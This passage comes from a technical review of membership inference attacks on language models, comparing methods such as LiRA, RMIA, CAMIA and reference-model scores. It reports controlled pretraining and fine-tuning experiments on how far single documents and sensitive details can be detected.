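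The full attack needs models trained on the text, so testing a new text means training more models. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (Zhang, Bertran and Roth, 2024) describes an "offline" version that uses only the "out" models. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the "out" models' average loss on the text. The threshold is 3.27 nats for the paper and 1.05 for the notice, so the attack flags only the paper.

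Either version requires detailed knowledge of how the developer trained the target, and each additional model takes about as much computation to train as the target. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the target's score on a text, assuming the target did not train on it. Training these predictors requires known non-members, but the predictors can have a different design and tokenizer from the target. In tests on fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters, this method matched or exceeded LiRA's accuracy with as little as 6% of the computation. However, the comparison used only four LiRA models, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation for each text.

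### RMIA

RMIA, a cheaper variant of LiRA from 2024, can work with only one or two reference models. It divides the target's probability for a text by the average probability under the reference models, and then compares this ratio with the ratios for a random sample of other texts:

ratio(x) = probability of x under the target / average probability of x under the reference models

RMIA score = share of comparison texts z for which ratio(x) / ratio(z) is at least γ

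The attacker chooses γ, which is often close to 1. The technical paper's ratio of per-token probabilities is e^0.3, or about 1.35, and the notice's ratio is 1. If most comparison texts have ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, the paper's ratio is higher than nearly all of them and the notice's is higher than about half.

RMIA needs fewer models because the comparison texts show which ratios are normal for this target, so the attacker does not have to fit a distribution for each text. However, it does not measure how much the loss on a particular text varies between training runs. It still needs a reference model that resembles the target, and for a large pretrained target, even one can be too expensive to train.

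### Using the loss at each position

Chang and colleagues proposed an attack called CAMIA, which uses the sequence of token losses instead of only their average. They argue that memorization shows most clearly where the preceding text gives little help in predicting the next token. For example, the sentence after one about questioning could begin with almost any word, so "Curiosity" is much easier to predict if the model memorized the passage. When a word is part of a phrase repeated from earlier in the text, a model can predict it without having memorized the passage.

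CAMIA combines several measurements:

- the average loss over the first few hundred tokens, where the model has the least context
- how quickly the loss falls from token to token
- the share of tokens with a low loss, which a few extreme values cannot distort
- how irregularly the loss fluctuates
- the loss divided by the share of tokens in the text that are distinct, which corrects for repetition
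- how much the loss falls when the model first reads a copy of the text, since a copy should help less if the model has already memorized it

For each measurement, the attacker calculates the share of known non-members that look at least as much like members as the text does. The attacker can then add up these shares and flag the text as a member if the sum is low. The whole procedure took about 38 minutes for 1,000 texts, only slightly longer than computing the raw loss.

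### Subtracting the entropy

The free-energy paper estimates difficulty from the target model's own uncertainty. At each position, it computes the entropy, which is the average loss that the model would have if it drew the next token from its own distribution. It then subtracts a fraction λ of this from the actual loss:

free-energy score = average of (loss − λ × entropy)

The average includes only the first occurrence of each token in the text, and λ is 0.5. The name comes from a thermodynamics formula of the same form. If two texts both have a loss of 2 nats but entropies of 2 and 3, their scores are 1 and 0.5. The second looks more like a member because its loss is just as low even though the model's predictions were more spread out.

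As with a reference model, the correction works if the subtracted quantity varies with the loss. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the correction reduced the variance of the loss difference between members and non-members to 35–55% of its original value.

But training on a text also lowers the model's entropy on it, so entropy reflects memorization as well as difficulty. A completely memorized text has a loss and an entropy of zero, so its score is also zero. That score is low compared with that of most unseen texts, but it is not the lowest possible.

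### Training the model to reconstruct the text

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) change the model before they test it. They give it the beginning of each candidate text and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that share many words with the true one or with one of several decoys from other texts. They then generate new continuations and measure how closely these match the true one. They assume that the model learns to reconstruct a text more easily if its parameters already contain traces of that text.

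An improved version, ADRA+, also uses a loss-based score to set the weight of the true continuation in the reward. Both versions require access to the model's parameters and enough computation for reinforcement learning. They also train the model on hints about the candidate texts, including the non-members, so only the difference in reconstruction between members and non-members is evidence of membership, not a good reconstruction alone.

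### Which results come from sound splits

CAMIA's best results come from MIMIR's strict overlap filter. On arXiv papers and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the raw loss and 0.76 for a blind baseline. Under the lenient filter, where blind baselines are close to chance, Chang and colleagues measured these AUCs on a Pythia model of the same size:

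| Source | Blind | Raw loss | zlib | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | CAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Hacker News | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Web pages | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With at most 1,000 texts per group, the standard error is at least 0.013, so none of these methods shows a clear advantage over guessing.

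A correction can look better or worse than it is if members and non-members come from different distributions. Compressed length and the share of distinct tokens depend only on the text. If they differ between the two groups, dividing the loss by them adds a signal that can separate the groups without using the model. A good reference model removes differences in difficulty between the groups. On a split with such differences, its AUC can therefore be lower than that of the raw loss, even if it detects memorization better.

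The free-energy score had the highest average AUC on WikiMIA (0.696) and on a set of Stack Exchange posts (0.628), but both datasets have a date split, which makes these results unreliable. Its AUC of 0.85 on MIMIR's GitHub files is also unreliable. The raw-loss AUCs in that test closely match those that Chang and colleagues measured with an intermediate overlap filter, and a blind baseline had an AUC of 0.80 on GitHub under that filter.

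The free-energy paper also reports a small test that randomly split 111 Wikipedia texts, all too recent for the GPT-Neo model to have seen, into 56 for further training and 55 held back. After the model had seen each training text eight times, the free-energy score's AUC was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of the raw loss (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.1). This is evidence that the entropy correction can help when a model trains repeatedly on a few texts, but pretraining usually involves far fewer repetitions.

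Most of Yin and colleagues' tests also have a shift between members and non-members. They separate arXiv papers by date, and they use problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 2021 to 2024 as members and from 2025 as non-members. In another test, they trained a model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, used text by Google's Gemini as non-members, and obtained an AUC of 0.984. The AUC could also be high if the model had learned only DeepSeek's style.

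Yin and colleagues used a random split for a set of olympiad mathematics problems, on which they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model. The raw loss had an AUC of only 0.537, compared with 0.703 after subtracting the loss of the original Llama 2 model and 0.705 for ADRA+. A simple reference model therefore gave nearly all of the improvement without reinforcement learning. When the researchers paraphrased the problems, however, the AUC fell to 0.601 for the reference score but was still 0.685 for ADRA+, so reconstruction may detect content even after its wording changes.

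On the AIME problems, the reference score did worse than the raw loss (0.678 against 0.711). We would expect this if differences between the years helped the raw loss and the reference removed them. But with only 30 problems per year, the comparison is very uncertain.

### The reference decides what counts as memorized

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that nearly all of these scores compare the model's probability for a text with a reference, and that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorized. The raw loss in effect uses a reference that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so anything that makes the text predictable counts, including grammar. If the reference is a general language model, grammar and common phrases largely cancel out, but whatever the target model learned about a specialized subject still counts.

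Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters. The base model has a loss of 3.0 nats on each of two letters, one from the training data and one that the hospital held back. Fine-tuning teaches the model the usual format and vocabulary, which lowers the loss on the held-back letter to 2.0. The loss on the training letter falls to 1.8. Subtracting the base model's loss gives scores of −1.0 for the held-back letter and −1.2 for the training letter, so both seem heavily memorized.

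To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues randomly split the fine-tuning data into two halves and train a model on each. The model trained on the other half serves as the reference, and it has also learned the format. If its loss is 2.0 on both letters, the scores are 0 and −0.2. Averaged over many random splits and training runs, the magnitude of this difference in loss equals the effect of including the text in a training set of that size, which is what counterfactual memorization measures. The method needs only two models, but the result from a single pair is noisy.

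The format lowered both losses equally, so the two references give the same ranking of the letters. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on some letters more than others for reasons unrelated to membership, using the base model as the reference leaves that variation in the scores, which usually lowers the AUC.

Using a reference model trained on the other half of the data still leaves open what counts as memorization. If both halves contain the same standard paragraph, both models can learn it and the score will be close to zero, even though the target may be able to reproduce the paragraph word for word. A reference model that had never trained on any copy of the paragraph would give it a strongly negative score.

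## What controlled pretraining runs show

On well-matched texts, most of the attacks described so far had AUCs close to 0.5. Either pretraining leaves hardly any trace of a single text, or the attacks fail to detect the trace it leaves. To find out which, researchers have to train models with and without the same texts and measure how the models differ.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models from scratch for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of pretraining of an existing model, OLMo 2 1B, after inserting their own documents.

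### Attacking models trained from scratch

Hayes and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on texts from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment, they drew a pool of texts and trained each model on a random half of it, so members and non-members differ only in whether the model was trained on them. The largest training sets had about 50 million texts, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000.

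They attacked the models with LiRA, which did better than RMIA in their tests. Adding reference models helped less and less. For a 140-million-parameter target, going from 2 to 16 reference models raised the AUC by 13.3%, from 16 to 128 by another 7.6%, and from 256 to 512 by only 0.2%. They used 128 in most experiments, so a shortage of reference models does not explain the results.

To imitate ordinary pretraining, they trained each model for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate the best balance between model size and data for a given amount of computation. The AUCs were:

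| Parameters | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All of these AUCs are above chance, so members are somewhat detectable after one pass over the data. But none reaches 0.7, even though the attacker knew the training procedure and could train 128 similar models. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, only 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from picking at random.

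### Model size, data size and repetition

The AUC in the table does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Larger models in this experiment were also trained on more data, and the two changes have opposite effects on AUC. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate rose consistently with size. They repeated this attack 16 times for each size with different random seeds, and the results varied more for the larger models.

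They also kept the model at 140 million parameters and varied the training data from 50,000 to 10 million texts. The AUC was highest, at 0.753, with about a million texts, and below 0.7 at both extremes. We would expect the decline with more data if a model has a limited capacity for details of individual texts. The low AUC for very small datasets is more surprising. It may be because a single pass over 50,000 texts involves few training steps, so the model has learned little.

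If size and data had cancelled out exactly, the AUCs in the table would be about the same. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may account for some of the scatter, and that another rule for choosing the amount of data might give steadier results. In a separate experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after one epoch instead of 0.678. They attribute this to variation between runs and a substantially different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The difference equals most of the range of AUCs in the table, so the drop at 489 million parameters is weak evidence about models of that size.

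Repetition had a clearer effect. When they continued training the 140-million-parameter model on the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. But ten epochs also mean ten times as much training. In another experiment, they kept the total number of training tokens constant for a 44-million-parameter model. One pass over the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, and two passes over half of it gave 0.744.

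The improvement appeared only at thresholds that allowed more false positives. At very low false-positive rates, LiRA identified a smaller share of members after the later epochs than after the earlier ones.

### Decisions that change when the model is retrained

An attack can have the same AUC against two models and still flag different texts. Hayes and colleagues measured how often this happens by training a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that determines the order of the texts. They attacked all 127 models with the same reference models. The AUC varied little, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007.

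For each text, they then computed a flip rate, the probability that the attack reaches different decisions for two of these models. If the attack calls the text a member for M of the 127 models, then

flip rate = 2 × M × (127 − M) / (127 × 126)

The flip rate is 0 if the decision is always the same and about 0.5 if the decisions are evenly split. Hayes and colleagues count a text as a coin flip if a statistical test cannot distinguish its decisions from 127 tosses of a fair coin, which means the attack labels the text a "member" for between 52 and 75 of the 127 models.

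With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members were coin flips, compared with about 0.03% of non-members. Counting every text with a flip rate of at least 0.4 raises the share of members to 39.8%. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the members the attack correctly flagged were coin flips.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that for such texts, even a correct decision is not reliable knowledge about membership, because it depends on chance variation in training. This seems too strong for a text that the attack has flagged. Suppose the attack would flag a text for half of the models that trained on it, but for only one in a thousand of those that did not. A flag would then be good evidence that this particular model trained on the text. A "non-member" decision would be weak evidence that it did not, since the attack would miss half of the models that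 trained on the text. This reasoning depends on the false-positive rate for the text being close to the average, which an attacker can't easily check.

The instability matters more for developers who want to know which texts are at risk before they release a model. As with the image classifiers that Jebreel and Sánchez retrained, testing one run does not identify the texts that the next run will expose. The models in this experiment were trained on far less data than usual for their size (the Chinchilla rule would give about 15 million texts), which makes the attack stronger, so the share of coin flips could be different in ordinary pretraining.

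Changing the order of the texts may cause some of the flips. In a 140-million-parameter model trained for one epoch, LiRA's average probability of recognizing a member was close to 0.5 for texts seen during most of the run and higher for texts seen in the last steps. A text that comes late in one run and early in another could therefore be detectable in only one of the two models. Long texts and texts with unusual words were also easier to recognize.

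### Inserting documents into OLMo 2's training

LiRA experiments need many models similar to the target, which is too expensive for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Banaei and colleagues needed to train only one new model. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final stage called mid-training, during which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. It published the model from before this stage, the data, the random seed that determines the order of the data, and the finished model. The researchers could therefore repeat mid-training with a few changes and use the institute's finished model as the control.

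The experiment had these steps:

1. They collected documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. For those that were supposed to be new to the model, they searched all of OLMo 2's training data for passages of 40 or more words in common and replaced 156 documents that had one.
2. They grouped documents of the same kind and similar length, sorted them by how hard the model found them before mid-training, and paired neighbours. This gave 7,814 pairs.
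3. For each pair, they used a random coin flip to decide which document to insert. The other became the held-out partner.
4. They put the inserted documents in place of some of the original training text. This changed 0.2% of the 4,096-token windows in the training sequence, and the treated model and the control read the same text everywhere else.
5. They computed the loss of both models on every document.

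The gain on a document is the amount by which the treated model predicts it better than the control does:

gain(x) = loss of the control on x − loss of the treated model on x

The effect of insertion is the inserted document's gain minus its held-out partner's gain, averaged over the pairs. Because a coin flip determined which document in each pair was inserted, a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the insertion.

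The main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the document was new to the model and appeared once. The other pairs tested repeated copies, edited versions of Wikipedia pages the model had already trained on, and artificial or reformatted texts.

### The effect of one exposure

Inserting a document once lowered its loss by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (standard error 0.0004), which means the model gave its tokens about 2% higher probability on average. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document had a larger gain than its partner. A result this large would be practically impossible if insertion had no effect.

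The raw loss barely separated members from non-members, with an AUC of 0.519, because loss varies far more with a document's difficulty than with whether the model trained on it. If losses are normally distributed, that AUC and the effect of 0.0221 nats imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.33 nats between documents, which is 15 times the effect. Other scores that use only the target model did a little better, with AUCs of 0.527 for Min-K%, 0.559 for Min-K%++, and 0.566 for the average difference between the loss at each position and the expected loss under the model's own predictions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none of these scores identified more than 1.6% of members.

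These AUCs are close to those from CheckMIABench. The OLMo 2 experiment also shows that AUC can be low even when there is a real effect on nearly every document.

Subtracting a reference model's loss works better the more closely the reference resembles the target. Banaei and colleagues compared three:

| Reference model | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% |
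| OLMo 2 1B before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Official mid-training run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The control | 0.767 | 3.8% |

The model from before mid-training is the easiest for an outsider to obtain, but it was not trained on any of the last 50 billion tokens, so the difference in loss also reflects everything else the target learned from them. The run with another seed was trained on the same data as the control, in a different order. On documents that neither model had trained on, the difference between their losses had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 nats, so using either as the reference gives almost the same result.

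Few outsiders could train such a reference model. Even for OLMo 2, the result is the best case, because the second official run used exactly the right data mixture.

### Why single documents remain hard to identify

Even with the control as the reference, the attack catches only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. With the threshold set for the 1% rate, precision is 79% if half of the candidates are members, 17% if 5% are, and 0.8% if 0.2% are. In the last case, which is close to the share of training windows that the researchers replaced, more than 99 out of 100 candidates flagged as members would be non-members.

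Banaei and colleagues also tried to list the members with a procedure meant to limit non-members to 5% of the documents listed. With the reference score, the procedure listed no members, even when half of the candidates were members. Dividing each document's score by its standard error, which gives less weight to scores that rest on a few noisy tokens, raised the true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 3.8% to 8.8%. The procedure then listed an average of 54 of the 4,832 members, along with 3 non-members.

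Longer texts improve the attack only up to a point. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 when the attacker used only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 with the first 4,096. Using the rest of the paper added almost nothing. By then the noise from individual tokens has mostly averaged out, but documents still vary in how much the whole training change affected them.

This variation also explains why some kinds of document are much easier to identify than others. The average effect was similar for Stack Exchange posts (0.0251 nats) and full arXiv papers (0.0232 nats), but the posts' scores varied much less, so their AUC was 0.962, compared with 0.718 for the papers. With a separate threshold for each source and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack caught 52% of the posts and about 6% of the papers. A short, formulaic post can therefore be identifiable after a single exposure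 if the attacker has a nearly identical reference model and enough comparable posts to set the threshold.

The attacker also needs the text in the form the model read. In a small additional test with 271 pairs, the researchers inserted papers converted from their LaTeX source files. The effect on versions of the same papers extracted from PDFs was only 35% as large as on the inserted text (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%).

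### Thirteen pairs are enough for a collection

The same weak signal is sufficient to detect training on a set of documents. The differences between inserted documents and their partners have a mean of 0.0221 nats and a standard deviation of 0.0309, a ratio of 0.71. When we average over several pairs, the mean stays the same and the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, we need about

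number of pairs = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

and therefore 13 pairs. The two constants are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 of their pairs at random, and the test detected the effect in 81% of draws. With the other official run as the reference, they need 14 pairs. With the model from before mid-training, they need 87, which is still a modest number for a publisher with thousands of articles.

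Averaging also works without pairs. If the attacker compares the mean score of 10 random members with that of 10 random non-members, the AUC rises from 0.767 to 0.949. With 20 of each, it rises to 0.990.

However, averaging removes only random variation. If the suspected documents differ systematically from the comparison documents, a larger collection makes the false result more convincing.

### Gains on papers the model never read

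The held-out partners illustrate this problem. The treated model did not train on them, but it predicted them better than the control did, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token. The gain was 0.0421 nats on held-out arXiv papers, nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. It was 0.0107 nats on Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 on Stack Exchange posts.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, and training on them made the model better at predicting such papers in general, including ones it had not seen. Some of the gain could instead come from hardware settings, which differed between the new run and the institute's. But a hardware difference would not obviously favour arXiv, and two official runs with different hardware settings had nearly equal average losses on unseen documents.

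An auditor who compared the treated model with the control on a collection of inserted arXiv papers, with no other papers for comparison, would find an average gain of about 0.065 nats, but only 0.023 of that comes from training on those particular papers. Comparing the papers with Stack Exchange posts would be similarly misleading. When Banaei and colleagues made this comparison with sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had not been trained on, the test wrongly identified them as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

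A reference model doesn't solve this problem, since the shift appears even with the control. Measuring how much of the gain comes from learning the subject or style requires comparable documents that the model was not trained on.

### Repeated documents

For arXiv papers, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Exposures | Effect (nats per token) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
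|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

It kept growing, to 0.3281 nats with 16 copies and 0.7258 with 32, with no sign of levelling off. The true-positive rates use the control as the reference. They are imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, and the threshold depended on one or two held-out papers.

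Extra copies increased the effect more than they improved detection. Eight copies had about seven times the effect of one, but the effect also varied more from paper to paper, so its ratio to the standard deviation rose only from 0.61 to 2.21. Even after eight exposures, precision would be only 13% if 0.2% of candidates were members, though it would be 81% if 5% were.

If the standard deviation between documents stays at 0.33 nats, the effects of 0.159 nats after eight exposures and 0.726 nats after 32 correspond to raw-loss AUCs of roughly 0.63 and 0.94. An attacker without a reference model would therefore still do poorly after eight exposures but quite well after 32. Papers from a single source probably vary less in difficulty than the mixed collection that gave the 0.33 figure, so the AUCs could be higher.

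The spacing between copies seems to matter little. In 60 pairs, the researchers placed four copies within a span of 1% of the run. The effect was 0.0757 nats, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread over the whole stage.

### Forgetting during training

Banaei and colleagues measured the loss at checkpoints taken every 1,000 of the 23,852 training steps and found that the model had forgotten a great deal. Comparing documents only at the end of mid-training would have missed this, because those from early in the stage had almost the same effect as those from late in the stage.

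Each document's effect was zero until the model trained on it, then jumped and gradually declined. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps, the peak averaged 0.0843 nats, and 21% of it remained at the end of training. For those inserted after step 20,000, the peak averaged 0.0217 nats, and 82% remained. Early documents had a higher peak because the learning rate was higher, but more of their effect faded because more training followed. With this schedule, the two differences nearly cancelled, and both groups ended with an effect of about 0.018 nats.

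Over the whole stage, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures somewhat understate the forgetting, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 495 steps later on average, when the model had already forgotten part of what it had learned.

These measurements help explain why training on a document once has only a small effect. Each training step uses 512 windows, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a document that fills one window supplies only 0.2% of them. The step adjusts the parameters to fit the whole batch, so it improves the prediction of any one document only slightly. Later steps adjust the same parameters to fit other texts, which removes part of the improvement. The remaining improvement is small but nearly always positive, so it is easy to detect when averaged over many documents.

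The pattern also fits the finding that attacks on the small GPT-2-style models worked better for texts from the end of training. The size of this effect depends on the learning-rate schedule, because keeping the rate high for longer would leave stronger traces of the last texts.

### After post-training

Before release, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions. Banaei and colleagues applied the official procedure for OLMo 2 1B to both the treated model and the control, using the same data, order and seeds. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced the effect of one exposure from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats. Training on people's or models' preferences between answers then raised it to 0.0199, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left it at 0.0196, 89% of the original value.

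The AUC fell more, from 0.767 to 0.697, because the effect varied more between documents after post-training. Post-training also changed which documents showed the strongest effect, and the effects in individual pairs before and after it correlated at only 0.32. Stack Exchange posts lost most of their special vulnerability, with their AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for full arXiv papers rose slightly from 0.718 to 0.737.

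Post-training therefore does not erase the evidence, but the comparison requires a control model with the same post-training. Outsiders are even less likely to have one than a control for pretraining alone.

### How far the results extend

The largest models in both studies have about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. In the experiments with LiRA, larger models leaked more when the amount of data was fixed, and models of a fixed size leaked less when trained on more data, at least beyond a million texts. Commercial developers increase both model size and data, and we can't infer from results on small models which effect will dominate.

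Hayes and colleagues also trained their models on much less data per parameter, about 20 tokens in the main experiment compared with about 4,000 for OLMo 2 1B. Their AUCs of up to 0.7 therefore probably overestimate how well an attack would do on a small model trained on trillions of tokens.

The OLMo 2 results come from the last 1% or so of pretraining, and a rough calculation suggests that texts from earlier stages leave much smaller traces. An effect of 0.0221 nats is 0.032 bits per token. If the model retained that much about each of its 4 trillion pretraining tokens, it would store about 128 billion bits. Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could store only 3.6 billion bits. The average trace of a text from the main stage would then be at most about a thirty-fifth of the effect measured here, though texts that appear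 many times could still leave strong traces.

The researchers aligned every document with a training window and inserted thousands of documents at once, so the effect could also look larger or noisier than it would in ordinary training. The shifts caused by inserting so many documents probably account for much of the variation between arXiv papers. A control that differed by a single document would not have this noise, so it might identify that document more reliably. The researchers chose the reference score in advance but added the tests for collections, forgetting and post-training after fixing the original plan, so those results need confirmation on other models.

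## What the attack finds on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning leaves much clearer traces of individual texts than pretraining does. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles or Wikipedia text, thresholding the raw loss gave AUCs between 0.725 and 0.742. The same method gave an AUC of only 0.513 on the random split of the Pile for a pretrained Pythia model nearly a hundred times as large.

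The small size of the training set explains much of this. Ilić and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 1.28 million tokens. If GPT-2's 124 million parameters can store 3.6 bits each, as Morris and colleagues estimated for other small models, that is about 350 bits per training token. Even if pretraining had already used 95% of this capacity, the remaining 17 bits per token would be enough to store the whole set, since picking one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 16 bits. Developers also tend to train on a fine-tuning set several times.

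The attacker usually has a good reference model too, because many developers start from a public base model. The base model has the same architecture and tokenizer as the fine-tuned one and differs only by the fine-tuning.

### Essays, job applications and clinical cases

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied which fine-tuning settings lead to memorization of sensitive details, mostly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three kinds of text:

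- Student essays containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, which the publishers of the collection had replaced with invented ones. The model learned to predict every token.
- Invented files on job applicants, each made up of emails, interview notes and other paperwork. The model learned to find the applicant's email address, phone number and postal address in the file.
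- Published clinical cases, to each of which the researchers attached an invented patient code such as ZYRA-4927. The model learned to give the diagnosis after reading the case.

The test for memorization of the job files and clinical cases removes the document and leaves only the applicant's name and application number, or the patient code. A model can then give the right answer only from memory.

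As in the method described earlier, they trained one model on each half of the records. They counted the sensitive details in a model's training half as members and those in separate test records as non-members. They scored each detail by its loss, by a variant of Min-K%++, by its rank among similar decoys, and by comparison with the model trained on the other half. Unless stated otherwise, the normalized AUCs below (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) are averages over these four scores.

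Some of the groups were very small. One set of experiments had only 20 clinical cases as members, so a model that had memorized nothing could easily reach a normalized AUC of 0.26 by chance. The essays had 772 member details but only 48 non-member details, for which Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a corresponding limit of about 0.17.

### What raised the AUC

In most runs, memorization increased when training continued past the epoch with the lowest validation loss. It typically levelled off after about ten times as many epochs. In the 35 job-file configurations mentioned earlier, the average AUC for the loss on the secret rose from 0.730 at the lowest validation loss to 0.878 after longer training. The AUC for the loss on all tokens rose from 0.452 to 0.649, so an auditor who scored whole records at the earlier checkpoint would have found no sign of memorization.

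Smaller training sets also led to more memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that this is because each record in a small set accounts for a larger share of the updates. Extra passes over the data don't explain the effect in general, since the model made more passes over smaller sets before the validation loss stopped falling only for the clinical cases. Ilić and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. When they increased the training set for a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 10,000 to 250,000 Wikipedia sequences, the AUC of the raw loss fell from 0.583 to 0.542.

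Higher learning rates increased memorization in 14 of 15 series of experiments, even though each run stopped at its own lowest validation loss. On clinical cases, the normalized AUC for the loss-based score rose from about 0.3 at the lowest rate to 0.8 at the highest, while the AUC for the score that compares the two halves stayed near 0.65. A higher rate makes a model more confident about everything it trains on, and this effect cancels out when the reference model used the same rate. The result therefore depends partly on the score, but models with a higher rate still tended to memorize more than others that had reached the same training loss. The researchers could not explain why.

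A further experiment varied how hard it was to work out the secret. The model had to give a "portal number" that the researchers had calculated from six facts in the applicant's file, using one of five rules of increasing difficulty. The models learned only the easiest rule. Because they could derive the numbers with that rule, they had memorized almost nothing when the validation loss was lowest. With the harder rules, they could lower the training loss only by memorizing which number belonged to which applicant, and they did this more the longer they trained.

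The effect of model size was inconsistent. On the essays, the 1-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller ones when all had the same learning rate. But it memorized less than the 70-million-parameter model when the researchers gave it a tenth of that model's rate, as developers often do with larger models.

### Why early stopping helps least with rare details

Developers often stop training when the validation loss stops falling. This prevents much of the memorization that longer training would cause, but the validation loss is an average over all tokens, and few of those tokens belong to sensitive details. Suppose phone numbers account for 1% of the tokens in a set of essays. If another epoch lowers the loss on the other tokens by 0.03 nats and raises the loss on unseen phone numbers by 1 nat, the validation loss still falls by about 0.02 nats. Training therefore continues,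 and the model sees every phone number in the training set again.

The model cannot infer a phone number from the rest of an essay, so it can only memorize the number. Memorization of such details rose from the start of training on the essays, but on the job files, where the model had to produce only the sensitive details, memorization stayed flat until the validation loss reached its minimum.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested an extreme case with 20 applicants whose "favourite number" appeared nowhere in their files. When they trained a model on these 20 records alone, the validation loss was lowest after one epoch. When the records made up 1% of a set of ordinary job files, the validation loss kept improving for about ten epochs because the model was still learning the ordinary task. The ratio of the model's probability for the secret numbers to the reference model's was 66 times as high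 in the mixed set as with the 20 records alone for a model with 70 million parameters, and 15 times as high for one with 160 million. These factors are rough because results varied widely between random seeds.

The AUC was close to 1 in both cases and could not show this difference, so the researchers compared the probabilities directly.

The effect occurs only when the ordinary task takes several epochs to learn. In a related experiment that hid clinical cases among other records, the effect disappeared with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which learned the ordinary task in one or two epochs.

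### A penalty on memorized tokens

To reduce memorization without having to mark the sensitive details, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first train a reference model on half of the data. They then train the target model on the other half with a modified loss for each token:

−ln p_target + w × max(0, ln p_target − ln p_reference − ε)

The first term is the usual loss. The second is a penalty that applies only when the target gives the token a higher probability than the reference does. ε sets how much higher it must be, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If both models have learned that "Yours" often precedes "sincerely", the difference is small and training proceeds normally. If the target gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the penalty applies. When w is 1, the penalty cancels the first term's push towards a higher probability, and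 when w is 2, it reverses that push.

They compared the method with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise. A smaller privacy budget, also written ε, gives a stronger guarantee. They also compared it with LoRA, which freezes the base model's parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The table shows results on the essays for a model with 70 million parameters. The last column gives the highest normalized AUC among the four scores.

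| Method | Loss on unseen essays (nats) | Highest normalized AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, a common measure against overfitting | 3.48 | 0.62 |
| Penalty (w = 2, ε = 0.05) | 3.55 | 0.12 |
| LoRA | 3.36 | 0.21 |
| LoRA with penalty (w = 1, ε = 0) | 3.37 | 0.17 |
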